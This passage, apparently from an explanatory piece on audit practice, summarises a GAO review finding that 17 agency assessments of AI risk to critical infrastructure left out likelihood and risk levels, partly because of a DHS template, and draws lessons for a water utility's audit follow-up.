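The sixth was evaluating the level of risk, which combines how likely an event is with how much harm it would do. None of the 17 did this fully, and only one identified likelihood at all. The agencies had described what could go wrong and listed sensible precautions, but they hadn't made clear which risks mattered most or which risk each precaution addressed. One assessment mentioned multiple strategies for keeping networks reliable but didn't name any.

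The agencies blamed a 90-day deadline and a lack of data about a fast-changing technology. GAO also blamed the Department of Homeland Security, whose template left out likelihood, the level of risk and any link between risks and precautions. Most agencies had filled in the template they received, so the same gap appeared in nearly every sector. Comparing all 17 assessments exposed the common cause of the gap, which an auditor who looked at only one might have blamed on its writers.

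GAO's method was good at finding missing parts, but it didn't test whether the contents were true. An agency could score "fully" for identifying uses of AI even if some uses on its list didn't exist. An operator's audit also has to trace findings to the plant.

The department had issued a better template in August 2024, but it still left out likelihood. The department agreed with GAO's recommendation to fill the remaining gaps and promised new guidance by 31 March 2025. As of February 2026, GAO still listed the recommendation as open. The department had paused the wider infrastructure policy behind the work while the government reviewed it, and now expected to finish by 31 March 2027, two years late. The water works can reduce the risk of a similar delay by giving each audit finding an owner and a due date, and by having the board ask about overdue findings at every meeting.
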